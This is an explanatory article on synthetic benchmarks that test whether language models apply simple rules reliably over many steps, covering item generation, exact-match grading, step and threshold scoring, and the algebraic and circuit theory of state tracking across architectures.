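# Synthetic tests of whether language models apply simple rules reliably

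## What a rule-application test is

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers, to compare them. A rule-application test is a benchmark that states a rule so simple that applying it once is trivial, and requires the model to apply it a known number of times. Items get harder only because that number increases. A program called the generator writes each item and computes the correct answer.

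*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a running sum. In its sample prompt (the text the model receives), a small dictionary gives apple the value 5, banana 0 and cherry 7. The model starts from zero, looks up each word on a list and adds its value to the total. For "apple, banana, cherry" the answer is 12. Each application of the rule is one step, so this item has three steps. An item with 300 steps has the same rule and dictionary but a longer list, which changes only the step count (the number of steps the item requires).

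A model that gets the short item right can follow the instruction, find a value and add. The long item needs no other skill, so if the model gets it wrong, the cause must be the repetition or the length of text that comes with it. Failure on both items would be much harder to interpret, since the model might have misread the task. A very small error rate per step is enough to make a model pass the short item and fail the long one. If a model does 99% of single steps correctly, makes errors at random and never repairs them, it will finish 97% of the three-step items and about 5% of the 300-step ones. Sinha and colleagues found a similar pattern. Most of their models were near-perfect on the first step, but even the best of those answering directly fell below 50% within 15 steps.

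Other rules can be applied to each item separately. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models replace each letter of a string with the next one in a short alphabet, with the last letter becoming the first. With the alphabet A to D, ADBAA becomes BACBB. In the running sum, by contrast, each step needs the total from the previous step. Researchers call this state tracking, which means keeping track of a value as a sequence of updates changes it.

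How simple is simple enough? *Instruction Capacity* (2026) sets a strict standard with rules such as "replace every *lake* with *stone*". A rule of that sort concerns one word, contains no smaller requirements, and has exactly one right outcome wherever it applies. Following it takes no understanding of the surrounding text. (The experiments there increase the number of different rules in force at once, which is another way of adding load.)

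Newer models also fail to apply simple rules reliably. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro strings of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long, and told them to reproduce each string exactly. All three failed on a substantial fraction of the strings, and accuracy often dropped well below 50% on longer ones. Wen and colleagues chose strings with many repeated stretches, and among strings of 1,000 symbols, accuracy fell as the repetition increased. They suspect that the models find their place by looking for similar nearby text, which fails when many places look alike.

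### Terms used in these tests

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole common words, pieces of rarer ones, or single characters. A model may have trouble with the letters inside a token but not with the rule, and test designers try to keep that from affecting the score. Sinha and colleagues chose short English words and two-digit numbers for this reason. In *Instruction Capacity*, both words of every rule are single tokens for all the models compared.

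The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Hou and colleagues say that current models have windows of roughly 100,000 tokens or more. In their experiments, accuracy collapsed at lengths between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and the task, so the models had not filled their windows. A model may still become less reliable on a long text that fits well within its window, and a low score alone does not rule this out.

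Thinking is text that a model writes for itself before it answers, usually after being trained to reason this way. It lets the model write down intermediate results, and it can greatly affect scores. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right at its maximal reasoning setting and 14.2% at its minimal one. A score on a rule-application test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reasoning setting.

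Tool use means calling other software, such as a calculator or a code interpreter. A few lines of Python solve the running sum at any length, so researchers usually switch tools off. Sinha and colleagues argue that testing models without tools is still worthwhile because much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program, and because calling the right tools in the right order is itself a procedure the model must carry out reliably. This is a reasonable defence of studying long procedures, but it gives no reason to trust a model with a long column of figures when a calculator is available.

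Rule-application tests use exact-match grading, which counts an answer as correct only if all of it matches the generator's answer. Hou and colleagues give the example of 2342342 + 3442342, where the only correct answer is 5784684. Translations and summaries have many acceptable versions, so grading them requires human judgment or approximate measures. Exact match needs neither, but it gives no partial credit, so a 300-letter string with one wrong letter scores the same as one that is entirely wrong.

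Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Training data may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 could exactly reproduce a missing answer option 57% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Contamination does not help every model equally, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date does not prove a test clean. A generator deals with the problem more directly because it can produce new items for every evaluation,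 such as a random list of 300 words, whose answers nobody has published.

### Knowledge, planning and execution

Ordinary benchmark questions mix several demands. Sinha and colleagues distinguish three, using the example of booking a flight. Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, such as checking each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, applying any discounts, and then comparing the flights. Knowledge is information about the different types of step and how to combine them. Execution is carrying out the plan for flight after flight without losing track. If the booking is wrong, the result alone does not show which of the three failed.

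School-style word problems have the same defect. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) criticize GSM8K, a popular set of these problems, because a wrong answer may come from misreading the story, choosing the wrong operations or bad arithmetic. Their test presents the same product as digits, number words, an image or speech. They measure difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits, which gives 16 for 47 × 36. Accuracy often approached zero once this figure passed 100. The models scored above 99% on matched checks of whether they had perceived the numbers correctly, so most of the difficulty was in the computation.

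Rule-application tests are designed to measure only how well a model executes a rule. In the running sum, the dictionary supplies the knowledge and the list of words supplies the plan, so the model has nothing to recall or decide. Multiplication isolates execution less well because a model has to know a method and may choose among several, such as working column by column or rounding one factor and correcting afterwards.

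People can know a rule and still make mistakes when they apply it many times. Someone who understands addition can get a long column of figures wrong, and a teacher would not conclude from this that the person cannot add. Whether a language model's mistakes should be interpreted as charitably is disputed.

### Why researchers build them

In *L0-Reasoning Bench*, Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA coined the term "level-0" reasoning for the ability to "consistently and accurately apply simple rules across incremental steps". They consider it a prerequisite for all more sophisticated reasoning. In multi-digit arithmetic or a legal procedure, one small error can throw off the whole process. Their benchmark has models trace simple computer programs line by line, so the models don't have to infer rules from examples or search for a solution. They accept that external tools are naturally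 better at discrete rules, but think that a model still needs the ability for basic deduction and that it also makes a system more robust and easier to interpret.

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) contrast "mechanical" benchmarks with knowledge-based ones. A mechanical benchmark has synthetic input, an elementary rule and an exact output, and researchers can generate unlimited new instances. Their version, counting repeated symbols, is about as simple as a task can be. Dai and Fan argue that people routinely confuse three abilities: taking in a long text, solving benchmark tasks, and executing a procedure reliably. A buyer who reads only the leaderboard will assume that a model with the first two abilities also has the third, though it may not.

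Both groups broadly want a test in which a failure has few possible explanations, though their motives differ somewhat. Sun and colleagues see rule execution as a foundation for better reasoning systems, whereas Dai and Fan are looking for the point at which apparent rule-following breaks down.

### Earlier work, 2014 to 2024

Rule-application tests are older than today's chatbots. Sun and colleagues mention work from 2014 in which Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained neural networks to execute short programs. A year later, *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced twenty toy tasks, now known as bAbI. A simulation resembling a text adventure game generated short stories and the answers to questions about them. Each task tested one skill, much as a software test checks one function, so that success or failure would show clearly what a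 system could do. The closest thing to a step count was the number of facts a system had to combine. "Where is Mary?" requires one fact. Finding the football requires two, who picked it up and where that person is, and another task requires three.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, varied the length of the action sequences that networks had to produce. Their dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands from a small grammar, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times over. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. When the networks were trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and tested on sequences of 24 to 48, the best accuracy was 20.8%. The long test items also differed from the training set in more than length. According to *The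 EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of them used a command pattern that the training set lacked. Large language models later solved SCAN from a few worked examples, using a method from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that first breaks a long command into short ones.

bAbI and SCAN both supplied training examples of the task. With large language models, researchers could put the rule in the prompt and test a model as it came. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, did so with three tasks and made each one larger by degrees: more digits in a multiplication, more houses and attributes in a logic puzzle, a longer list in an optimisation problem. They also drew each calculation as a graph of sub-steps, which let them measure the longest chain of dependent operations separately from the number of values to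 keep in parallel. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and accuracy went almost to zero as the problems grew. Further training did not cure this. After about 1.8 million multiplication examples GPT-3 was nearly perfect on sizes it had practised and failed on larger ones.

Dziri and colleagues proposed two explanations. Models may match parts of a problem to similar parts in their training data instead of learning the procedure, and early errors may carry through all the later steps. The GPT-4 figure is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-5 multiplies well with thinking enabled, but researchers are still discussing both explanations.

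Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found evidence that GPT-4 partly applies a rule and partly relies on what is familiar or probable. They tested it on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and varied the number of places. With a prompt that led it through each word letter by letter, GPT-4 decoded 32% of the words on average. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then recovered towards 25, which is only one place in the other direction, as would be expected if every extra place added another chance of error. But accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, and it varied between 26% and 70% depending on how probable the answer was as text. Generating fresh test items therefore does not guarantee that the rule is unfamiliar.

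### What the evidence has to settle

Researchers disagree about what failures at high step counts show about a model. Dai and Fan found that every model they tested lost count at some length, and they conclude that current models only imitate rule-following within a limited range. Sinha and colleagues think such failures are execution errors that people have mistaken for an inability to reason. Both views imply that models will get long items wrong, so a low score cannot show which is right. Deciding between them requires evidence on how accuracy declines with each added step, what happens when researchers change one condition and hold the rest fixed, and what goes on inside the model as it fails.

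Failure on these tests may or may not matter outside them. Dai and Fan point to agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps and must keep track of constraints and intermediate results. Wen and colleagues give a simpler example, an agent that copies settings from a configuration file and gets one wrong. But real tasks often allow tools, several acceptable plans and a chance to undo mistakes, while a running sum allows none of these. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

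## How a test is generated, graded and scored

The designer of a rule-application test chooses a rule, a number of steps, the content of each item, a way to compute the answer, a prompt and a grading method. Each choice can rule out some explanation of a wrong answer other than a failure to apply the rule. *Instruction Capacity* (October 2026), by the independent researcher Hennadii Kutomanov, documents all of these choices in unusual detail. In his test, a model receives a list of rules such as "lake -> stone" and a text of unrelated nouns, and has to copy out the text, replacing every word that has a rule.

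### Choosing a rule

Kutomanov calls a rule of this kind atomic because each application is either right or wrong. "Use no commas" is not atomic, because a model can obey it in nineteen sentences and break it in the twentieth, and someone then has to decide how much the one failure matters.

The main criterion is that the rules be independent, so that obeying one does not change what another requires. Instructions about writing usually fail this criterion because they all apply to the same text. Kutomanov cites results for a rule that limits lines of code to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet satisfied it 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time when it was combined with five other style rules. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rates were 99% and 20%. Six rules may have been too many for the models, or six demands on the same lines of code may be harder to reconcile, and the results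 don't show which. In the word-replacement test, no replacement word is also a word to replace, so the rules never form chains such as *lake* to *stone* and *stone* to *fish*.

In state-tracking tests such as the running sum, each answer depends on the earlier ones by design. This makes grading harder, since one early mistake makes the later totals wrong too.

The rules should also be equally hard, or the score will depend on which ones the generator picks. Kutomanov started with the 123,455 entries of a pronouncing dictionary and kept the 2,220 that were singular, single-token nouns of one syllable and at least three letters. At NVIDIA, Sun and colleagues simplified their rules for a similar reason in the benchmark where models trace Python programs. They allowed addition, subtraction and tests of equality, but excluded multiplication, remainders and "less than", which models could not perform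 reliably even once. They also excluded long expressions to keep moving from one line to the next easy.

### Generating the items

The load in Kutomanov's test depends on the number of rules, the number of different words in the text, and how often each word occurs. One published item has two rules and four different words, each occurring five times, so its text is 20 words long and requires ten replacements.

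The settings have to range from almost certain success to almost certain failure. If they stop too early, the breaking point can only be guessed. Kutomanov gives the example of IFScale, a benchmark in which models must work up to 500 required words into a business report. The strongest models had not collapsed even at 500. His own items range from one rule to 256, and from 20 words to 10,240.

The generator then fills in the content at random, starting from a seed, which is a number that determines everything a random-number program will produce. New seeds give new items at the same difficulty, which prevents memorised answers and averages out any unusually easy or hard set of words. Kutomanov uses separate seeds for the word pairs, the text and the order of the rule list, so he can shuffle the list without changing the pairs and find out whether a rule fails because of its place in the list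 or its words. Anyone with the seeds and the three load settings can rebuild an item exactly.

Random content can contain accidental clues. In the word-replacement test, all words in the text occur equally often, so frequency is not a clue to which words have rules. The replacement words never occur in the original text, so any replacement word in a correct answer must come from a rule.

A program computes each answer, which removes errors and disagreements from the answer key. For word replacement, the program needs only one pass through the text. Sun and colleagues run each Python function on random inputs, record every line it executes, and discard any input that makes it crash.

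The prompt stays the same for every item. Kutomanov's template contains instructions to replace only the listed words, keep the word order and line breaks, and output nothing else. He treats any change of wording as a new version of the test. Keeping the wording fixed prevents it from affecting comparisons between items, but the score still applies only to that prompt. Sun and colleagues' prompt also includes four worked examples, each tracing the same program on a different input. These make the required format clear but make the input much longer.

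### Grading by program

Many benchmarks for open-ended instructions use a second language model as the judge, and this choice can greatly change the result. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Keno Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. The judge model accepted 65.7% of the answers as fully correct, while a program accepted 21.3%.

Grading programs also make mistakes, often over the position or format of an answer. If a model copies a long text perfectly except for one missing word near the start, a simple word-by-word comparison would mark almost everything after the gap as wrong. Kutomanov's grader avoids this by breaking the text into lines of ten words and matching the answer line by line, which limits the error to one line. It also ignores a polite opening or closing sentence if the rest of the answer has the same number of lines as the original. It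 counts any replacement it cannot locate as wrong.

This grader checks only the places where a rule applies. If a model changes an unlisted word by mistake, its replacement score does not drop as long as the line stays the same length. The measure therefore detects missed and wrong replacements much better than unnecessary ones.

Limits on the length of a reply can distort results more than misalignment can. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, a later revision of their counting paper, Dai and Fan (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to return only the count, but it wrote out its counting in prose. Under a limit of 128 tokens, 400 of its 460 replies in one condition broke off early. Its apparent counting limit, between 39 and 65 items depending on the answer format, was the point where it began writing prose. With 8,192 tokens, estimates for the same model ranged from 320 to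 424 items.

Dai and Fan also found a provider whose server reported errors inside messages marked as successful. Software that checked only the status code would have recorded an empty reply, which counts as a wrong answer. Dai and Fan excluded the affected models. A surprisingly low score is therefore a good reason to read some of the raw replies before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Scores for steps and for whole items

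Task accuracy is the share of items where the whole answer is correct. It suits work where one error spoils the result, but it falls quickly as items get longer, even when the error rate per step is small.

Step accuracy is the share of single steps done correctly, regardless of earlier mistakes. Suppose the correct totals in a running sum are 5, 12, 12 and 17, and a model writes 5, 11, 11 and 16. Three totals are wrong, but the model made only one mistake, when it added 7 to 5. It then correctly added 0 and 5 to the total it had. To measure step accuracy, the grader has to check each change from one total to the next, so the model must write down its intermediate totals.

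Counting single steps yields far more data per request. Kutomanov obtained 642,430 trials (a trial is one place where a rule applies) from only 2,958 requests. But trials from the same answer are not independent, because a difficult text or a model losing its place affects many of them together. Treating them as independent would make the results look much more precise than they are. Kutomanov's statistical model adjusts for the difficulty of each request.

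A third measure is the number of correct steps before the first error. Sun and colleagues report it alongside task accuracy and ignore everything after the error, since a model that takes a wrong branch in a program may be tracing the wrong lines from then on. The two measures can rank models differently. On traces averaging about 126 steps, GPT-4o averaged 112.5 correct steps before its first error and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 108.5, but GPT-4o completed only 76.4% of the traces correctly, against 83.3% for Claude. GPT-4o often failed by skipping steps near the end, which lowers the step count only slightly but makes the whole trace count as wrong.

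The number of steps to first error also depends on item length. A model that traces a 13-step program perfectly scores at most 13, so averages from tests with different item lengths are not comparable.

Horizon length is the step count at which task accuracy first falls below a chosen level, often 50%. It is easy to interpret because its unit is steps, but when there are few items at each length, a chance dip in accuracy can make it too short. For example, a model whose true accuracy is 70% at each of 15 lengths, tested on ten items per length, has about a 5% chance of getting fewer than half right at any one length. The chance that this happens at one or more of the 15 lengths is about 50%, and the reported horizon would then be much too short. Using more items per length, or fitting a smooth curve to all the results, reduces the problem.

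### Why an average hides the curve

Most benchmarks report one percentage for all their items. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that this number depends on the mix of difficulties as well as on the model. If s(z) is a model's success rate at difficulty z, the benchmark score is the average of s(z) over the difficulties of its items. Adding easy items therefore raises the score even though s(z) stays the same.

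In a Python-tracing test, Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA gave Llama 3.1 70B different numbers of worked examples and measured how many traces it got entirely right.

| Average steps in the trace | With 8 examples | With 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| 80 | 48.0% | 55.3% |
| 164 | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| 246 | 38.6% | 23.4% |
| Average of the four | 49.1% | 48.5% |

Scores were 8 percentage points higher with 32 examples in the prompt than with 8 on the two groups of shorter traces, but 9 points lower on the two groups of longer traces. The overall averages are nearly equal because these differences almost cancel. Which setting scores higher on a benchmark therefore depends on the trace lengths it includes.

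An average score can also miss progress altogether. Suppose a test has items with 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. If one model works reliably up to 120 steps and its successor up to 900, both pass at 100 and fail at 1,000, so they get the same score. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* proves more generally that no amount of repeated testing is guaranteed to detect an improvement that falls entirely within a gap between item difficulties.

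The same paper examines 25 popular benchmarks and finds that uneven mixes of difficulty are common. In ten of them, spreading the items evenly would move the average item by at least a tenth of the full difficulty range. An even spread is a neutral default, and a benchmark for a particular job might reasonably use a different spread. For most benchmarks, researchers have to estimate each item's difficulty from the successes and failures of many models before they can report accuracy by difficulty. The designer of a rule-application test sets the number of steps in each item, and can publish accuracy at every length without that estimate.

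### Finding a threshold with an adaptive ladder

Testing every length is slow, so a tester may prefer to search for the length at which a model fails. In the first version of their counting test, Dai and Fan used a search they call an adaptive randomized ladder, which starts at a target length, L, of 32 repeated symbols. The program picks 16 random lengths within 20% of the target (26 to 38 for a target of 32) and has the model count a sequence of each length. It then adds up the 16 errors, ignoring their signs, and divides the sum by 16 × L. The model passes if the result is under 5%, which at a target of 32 means an average error of less than 1.6 symbols.

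After each pass, the target length doubles to 64, 128, 256 and so on. After a failure, the program searches between the longest length the model has passed and the shortest it has failed, halving the gap each time. A model that fails at 32 gets the result "below 32" and no further tests.

The counts are random so that a model can't pass by guessing. Suppose a model can't count but can judge roughly how long a sequence is, and always answers with the target length. Because the true counts are spread evenly between 80% and 120% of the target, its errors are spread evenly between 0% and 20% and average 10%, which is twice the limit.

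To pass, the model would need 16 counts unusually close to the middle. A single error has a standard deviation of 20% divided by the square root of 12, or about 5.8% of the target. The average of 16 errors has a standard deviation a quarter as large, about 1.4%, so the 5% limit is about three and a half standard deviations below the expected 10%. Dai and Fan put the chance of passing at about 0.025%, or one in 4,000. An exact calculation for 16 independent, evenly spread errors gives about 0.017%. A model that guesses like this will almost never pass a level, let alone several in a row.

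The ladder is much worse at detecting a model that estimates well instead of counting. Suppose a model's answers are right on average but vary around the true count with a standard deviation of 5% of the target. Its average error is then about 4%, or about ten symbols at a target of 256. At that target it gives the exact count only about 3% of the time, yet it passes about nine times in ten. A model that always answers ten too low passes every time, because ten is 3.9% of 256. A pass therefore shows only that a model's errors are small relative to the length, although Dai and Fan described the ladder as measuring how far a model can preserve an exact tally.

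The revised version drops the tolerance. Dai and Fan now test each length once, starting at one symbol, and record whether the answer is exactly right. A program then tries every point where the record can be split in two. For each split, it calculates how probable the observed right and wrong answers would be, given the success rate on each side. The threshold is the split that makes those answers most probable, provided the model is right more than half the time below it and less than half the time above. If two success rates do not fit the record clearly better than one, no threshold is reported.

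Dai and Fan fit a threshold instead of just reporting the first wrong answer. In 284 of their 296 measurements, the model gave at least one exact answer at a length beyond its first mistake, so that mistake was usually an isolated slip. Testing more lengths also gives a model more chances to slip early. When Dai and Fan kept only every fifth result, the first error moved up by 12 lengths on average, while the fitted threshold typically moved by two.

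Exact matching makes guessing nearly useless. A model that narrows the count to four values and picks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of being right at more than half of 49 lengths. The fitted threshold is only an estimate from one run. Two scans of Claude Sonnet 5 gave thresholds of 89 and 64, and Dai and Fan advise against interpreting differences of 20% to 30% between models.

### What a step count leaves out

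Longer items usually differ from shorter ones in more than the number of steps. In the Python benchmark, traces average 13 steps in the shortest group and 246 in the longest. From the shortest group to the longest, the input with four worked examples grows from about 1,500 tokens to 13,000, and the correct answer grows from about 100 tokens to 3,100. A model that fails on the longest traces may be bad at repeating steps, at using a long input or at writing a long answer.

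Fifty steps place different demands on a model in different tests. In a running sum that asks only for the final answer, the input grows with each step, but the output stays short and the model has only one total to remember. When the model has to shift every letter of a string, the output grows too, but there is no total to carry. In word replacement, adding rules also gives the model more word pairs to remember.

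One remedy is to hold the number of steps fixed and change the length of the text. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) does this with lists of 11 items to count. A list takes up 11 tokens when the items are common English words, 31 when they are rare words, and 49 when they are random strings. Rare words and random strings are also less familiar than common words, so the comparison changes familiarity as well as length. A designer can instead add irrelevant text. When Dai and Fan asked a model to count while solving another problem, they also ran a control that replaced the problem with unrelated computer code of the same length.

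Designers can also keep the length fixed and change how often the rule applies, which Kutomanov found greatly affects accuracy. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, made about half the replacements correctly when there were eight rules for a text with eight different words, so that every word needed replacing. With eight rules and 64 different words, only one word in eight needed replacing, and the model made nearly all the replacements correctly even though the text was longer.

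### Kutomanov's result for GPT-4o mini

With enough variety in the items, statistics can separate conditions that tend to change together. Kutomanov does this with log-odds. The odds are the number of right replacements for each wrong one, so an accuracy of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Losing one unit of log-odds divides the odds by about 2.7. His model adds up the effects of several conditions on this scale:

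- Doubling the number of rules costs 0.43 units.
- The first eight places in the rule list make almost no difference, but rules in places 65 to 128 do about one unit worse than the first rule.
- Replacing every word costs about nine units compared with replacing very few.
- Text length has little effect up to roughly 270 words. Beyond that, each doubling costs 1.6 units at the start of the answer.
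- Far into a long answer, the position of the word matters most, and each doubling of the position costs 2.7 units.

In 995 of the 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped early, so the grader could not match the rest of the answer. This was more likely with longer texts and denser replacements, but the number of rules had no clear effect when Kutomanov held length and density fixed. The grader counts every replacement after that point as wrong, so part of the decline over a long answer probably comes from these mismatches rather than from forgotten rules.

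From these effects, Kutomanov calculates an "instruction capacity" of about 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct, give or take about six. The capacity falls to about 18 or 19 if every word in the text needs replacing. He starts with the log-odds in the easiest conditions, 18.8, and subtracts about 5, which corresponds to 95% accuracy after accounting for differences between requests. The resulting 13.8 is how far the log-odds can fall as rules are added. Each additional rule lowers them partly by lengthening the list and partly through its place in it.

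The result is more useful for comparing models under the same procedure than for predicting how a model would handle a real list of 37 instructions. The calculation counts the losses from all the rules against a single limit, although each replacement involves only one rule. By Kutomanov's curves, a replacement under the last of 37 rules loses only about three units, so under the easiest conditions it would succeed far more than 95% of the time. He notes that the capacity is not the point at which the success rate for a single replacement falls to 95%. The easiest conditions also cannot all be met with 37 rules. Keeping replacements down to one word in 16 would take at least 592 words of text, and a text that long already lowers accuracy.

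The measurement covers one small, old model, so there is nothing to compare it with yet, and Kutomanov sees no grounds for assuming that other models show the same patterns. Anyone can recompute the results from the published data, but the method for choosing which loads to test is not public. The run would have cost about $6 at OpenAI's prices. Kutomanov estimates that repeating the full procedure on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would cost about $9,500 per model, mainly because these models can write much longer answers and cost more per token.

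## What theory says about which rules can be tracked

Logs with the same number of updates can be easy or hard to follow, depending on the rule. If a log records 1,000 thermostat settings, a reader needs only the last entry to know the current setting. If it records 1,000 scores in a game, the reader needs all of them to find the total but can add them in any order. If it records 1,000 swaps among five cups, one of which hides a ball, the reader needs every swap in the right order to find the ball.

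*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) uses algebra to sort such rules into four levels. It also introduces StateBench, a rule-application test with matched items at every level. The thermostat, the game and the cups come from *StateBench*, the November 2026 announcement by Ai2, the research institute that released the benchmark.

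### Four kinds of update

With fixed assignment, a variable keeps its first value:

```
x = 4                  # x is 4
y = 7                  # x is still 4, y is 7
```

Finding x takes one lookup, however many lines follow. Reassignment by value replaces the old value with a new one that the text states outright:

```
x = 4                  # x is 4
x = 2                  # x is 2
```

Here a model has to find the latest assignment to x and can ignore the earlier ones. A self-referential update builds on the variable's own current value:

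```
x = 4                  # x is 4
x = (x + 98) % 100     # 4 + 98 = 102, so x is 2
```

The symbol % gives the remainder after division, which keeps x between 0 and 99. The running sum described earlier works the same way, except that its total can grow without limit. It therefore falls outside the four levels, which cover only rules with a finite number of possible states.

Assignment by reference gives one variable the current value of another, which makes swaps possible:

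```
x, y, z = 1, 2, 3      # x is 1, y is 2, z is 3
x, y = y, x            # x is 2, y is 1, z is 3
```

Swapping y and z next would give 2, 3, 1. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order would give 3, 1, 2. A model therefore has to account for the order of the swaps, which it doesn't need to do when adding a list of numbers.

### The algebra behind the levels

The algebra treats updates as elements of a monoid, a set in which carrying out any two updates in a row has the same effect as some single update in the set. The set also includes an update that changes nothing. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of a light switch, whose only updates are "flip" and "leave alone". Flipping twice has the same effect as leaving the switch alone.

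The word problem for a monoid is to find the single update that has the same effect as a sequence of updates. For the light switch, this means working out whether the number of flips is odd or even, and for five cups, which of the 120 possible rearrangements the swaps produce.

In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a cascade of simple parts can reproduce any finite monoid. In a cascade, what one part does may depend on the state of the parts before it. A car's odometer works like this, since the tens wheel moves only when the ones wheel passes 9. The parts are of four kinds:

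- a latch, which can change once and then stays as it is
- a flip-flop, which holds the last value written to it
- a counter that returns to its start after a prime number of positions
- a group of rearrangements in which order matters and which does not break down into smaller groups

Latches are enough for fixed assignment, and flip-flops are enough for reassignment by value. Self-referential updates also need counters. For example, adding modulo 100 takes an odometer with two ten-position wheels, and each wheel splits into a two-position counter and a five-position counter. Assignment by reference can need all four kinds of part.

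Petty and colleagues use the algebraic names for the levels: r-trivial, aperiodic, soluble and general finite. In an aperiodic monoid, repeating an update eventually has no further effect. For example, setting x to 2 a second time changes nothing, whereas adding 5 modulo 100 keeps changing x and returns it to its starting value after 20 repetitions.

Swaps belong to the hardest level only when there are at least five objects, because rearrangements of four or fewer can be broken down into counters. StateBench's items have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables. By the strict definition, the items with 2 or 4 variables are solvable even when they contain swaps, so the benchmark's score for the hardest level combines them with items that do belong there.

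How hard a game is to track depends on the notation as well as the rules. Merrill and colleagues proved that when each chess move is written only as its starting and final squares, tracking the board is as hard as tracking five objects as they are rearranged. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the same game easier to track.

### Why a fixed number of layers sets a limit

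Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from each token with information from earlier tokens. Each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel, so a longer text increases the total amount of computation but not the number of sequential steps.

Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by constant-depth circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with input length. These circuits may use the usual logic gates as well as gates that check whether at least k of their inputs are on. Circuits for the class NC1 have simpler gates, but their depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

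William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits in each number they store grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington had proved in 1989 that the word problem for five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a TC0 solution to it would give a TC0 solution to every problem in NC1. Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, though the question has been open for about 40 years. If they differ, no transformer of this kind can follow the five cups through sequences of every length.

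Merrill and colleagues extended the limit to S4 and Mamba, two designs that process text with a running memory and had looked better suited to state tracking. To test the prediction, they compared three sets of updates with 60 elements each, so that only the structure of the rule varied. The sets were addition modulo 60, a soluble set in which order matters, and the hard set of rearrangements of five objects. Simple recurrent networks, an older design, learned the hard set with one layer, but transformers, S4 and Mamba did not learn it with any fixed number of layers.

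### What each architecture can express

Below that ceiling, which rules a model can track depends on details of its architecture and on how precisely it stores numbers. Petty and colleagues combine earlier proofs with their own to classify several architectures by the rules they can track.

| Architecture | Numerical precision | Rules it can express at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with ordinary attention | Fixed number of bits | Fixed assignment |
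| Transformer with ordinary attention | Fixed, but higher inside attention | Fixed assignment and part of reassignment by value |
| Transformer with idealised attention | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Everything up to self-referential updates, and no further if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | Fixed number of bits | All reassignment by value and some self-referential updates |
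| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Fixed number of bits | All four levels |

Precision matters because a model has to tell positions apart. Sixteen bits can represent only 65,536 different numbers, so in a long enough text some positions must share a number. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length, every position can have a different number.

The idealised attention in the table uses only the earlier tokens with the highest score and averages them if they tie. To find the latest assignment, it gives every assignment the same score plus a small bonus that grows with position, so the latest one scores highest. For self-referential updates, it counts how many times each number is added. If the updates add 2, 4, 2, 1, 4 and 4, modulo 5, the model can count one 1, two 2s and three 4s in parallel, compute 1 + 4 + 12 = 17, and take the remainder, 2. Petty and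 colleagues' construction needs eight layers for such a counter, whatever the length of the sequence. They leave open whether ordinary attention with the same precision can do the same.

Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent design, which means that it carries a running memory from token to token. The memory is a matrix S, and each token updates it:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

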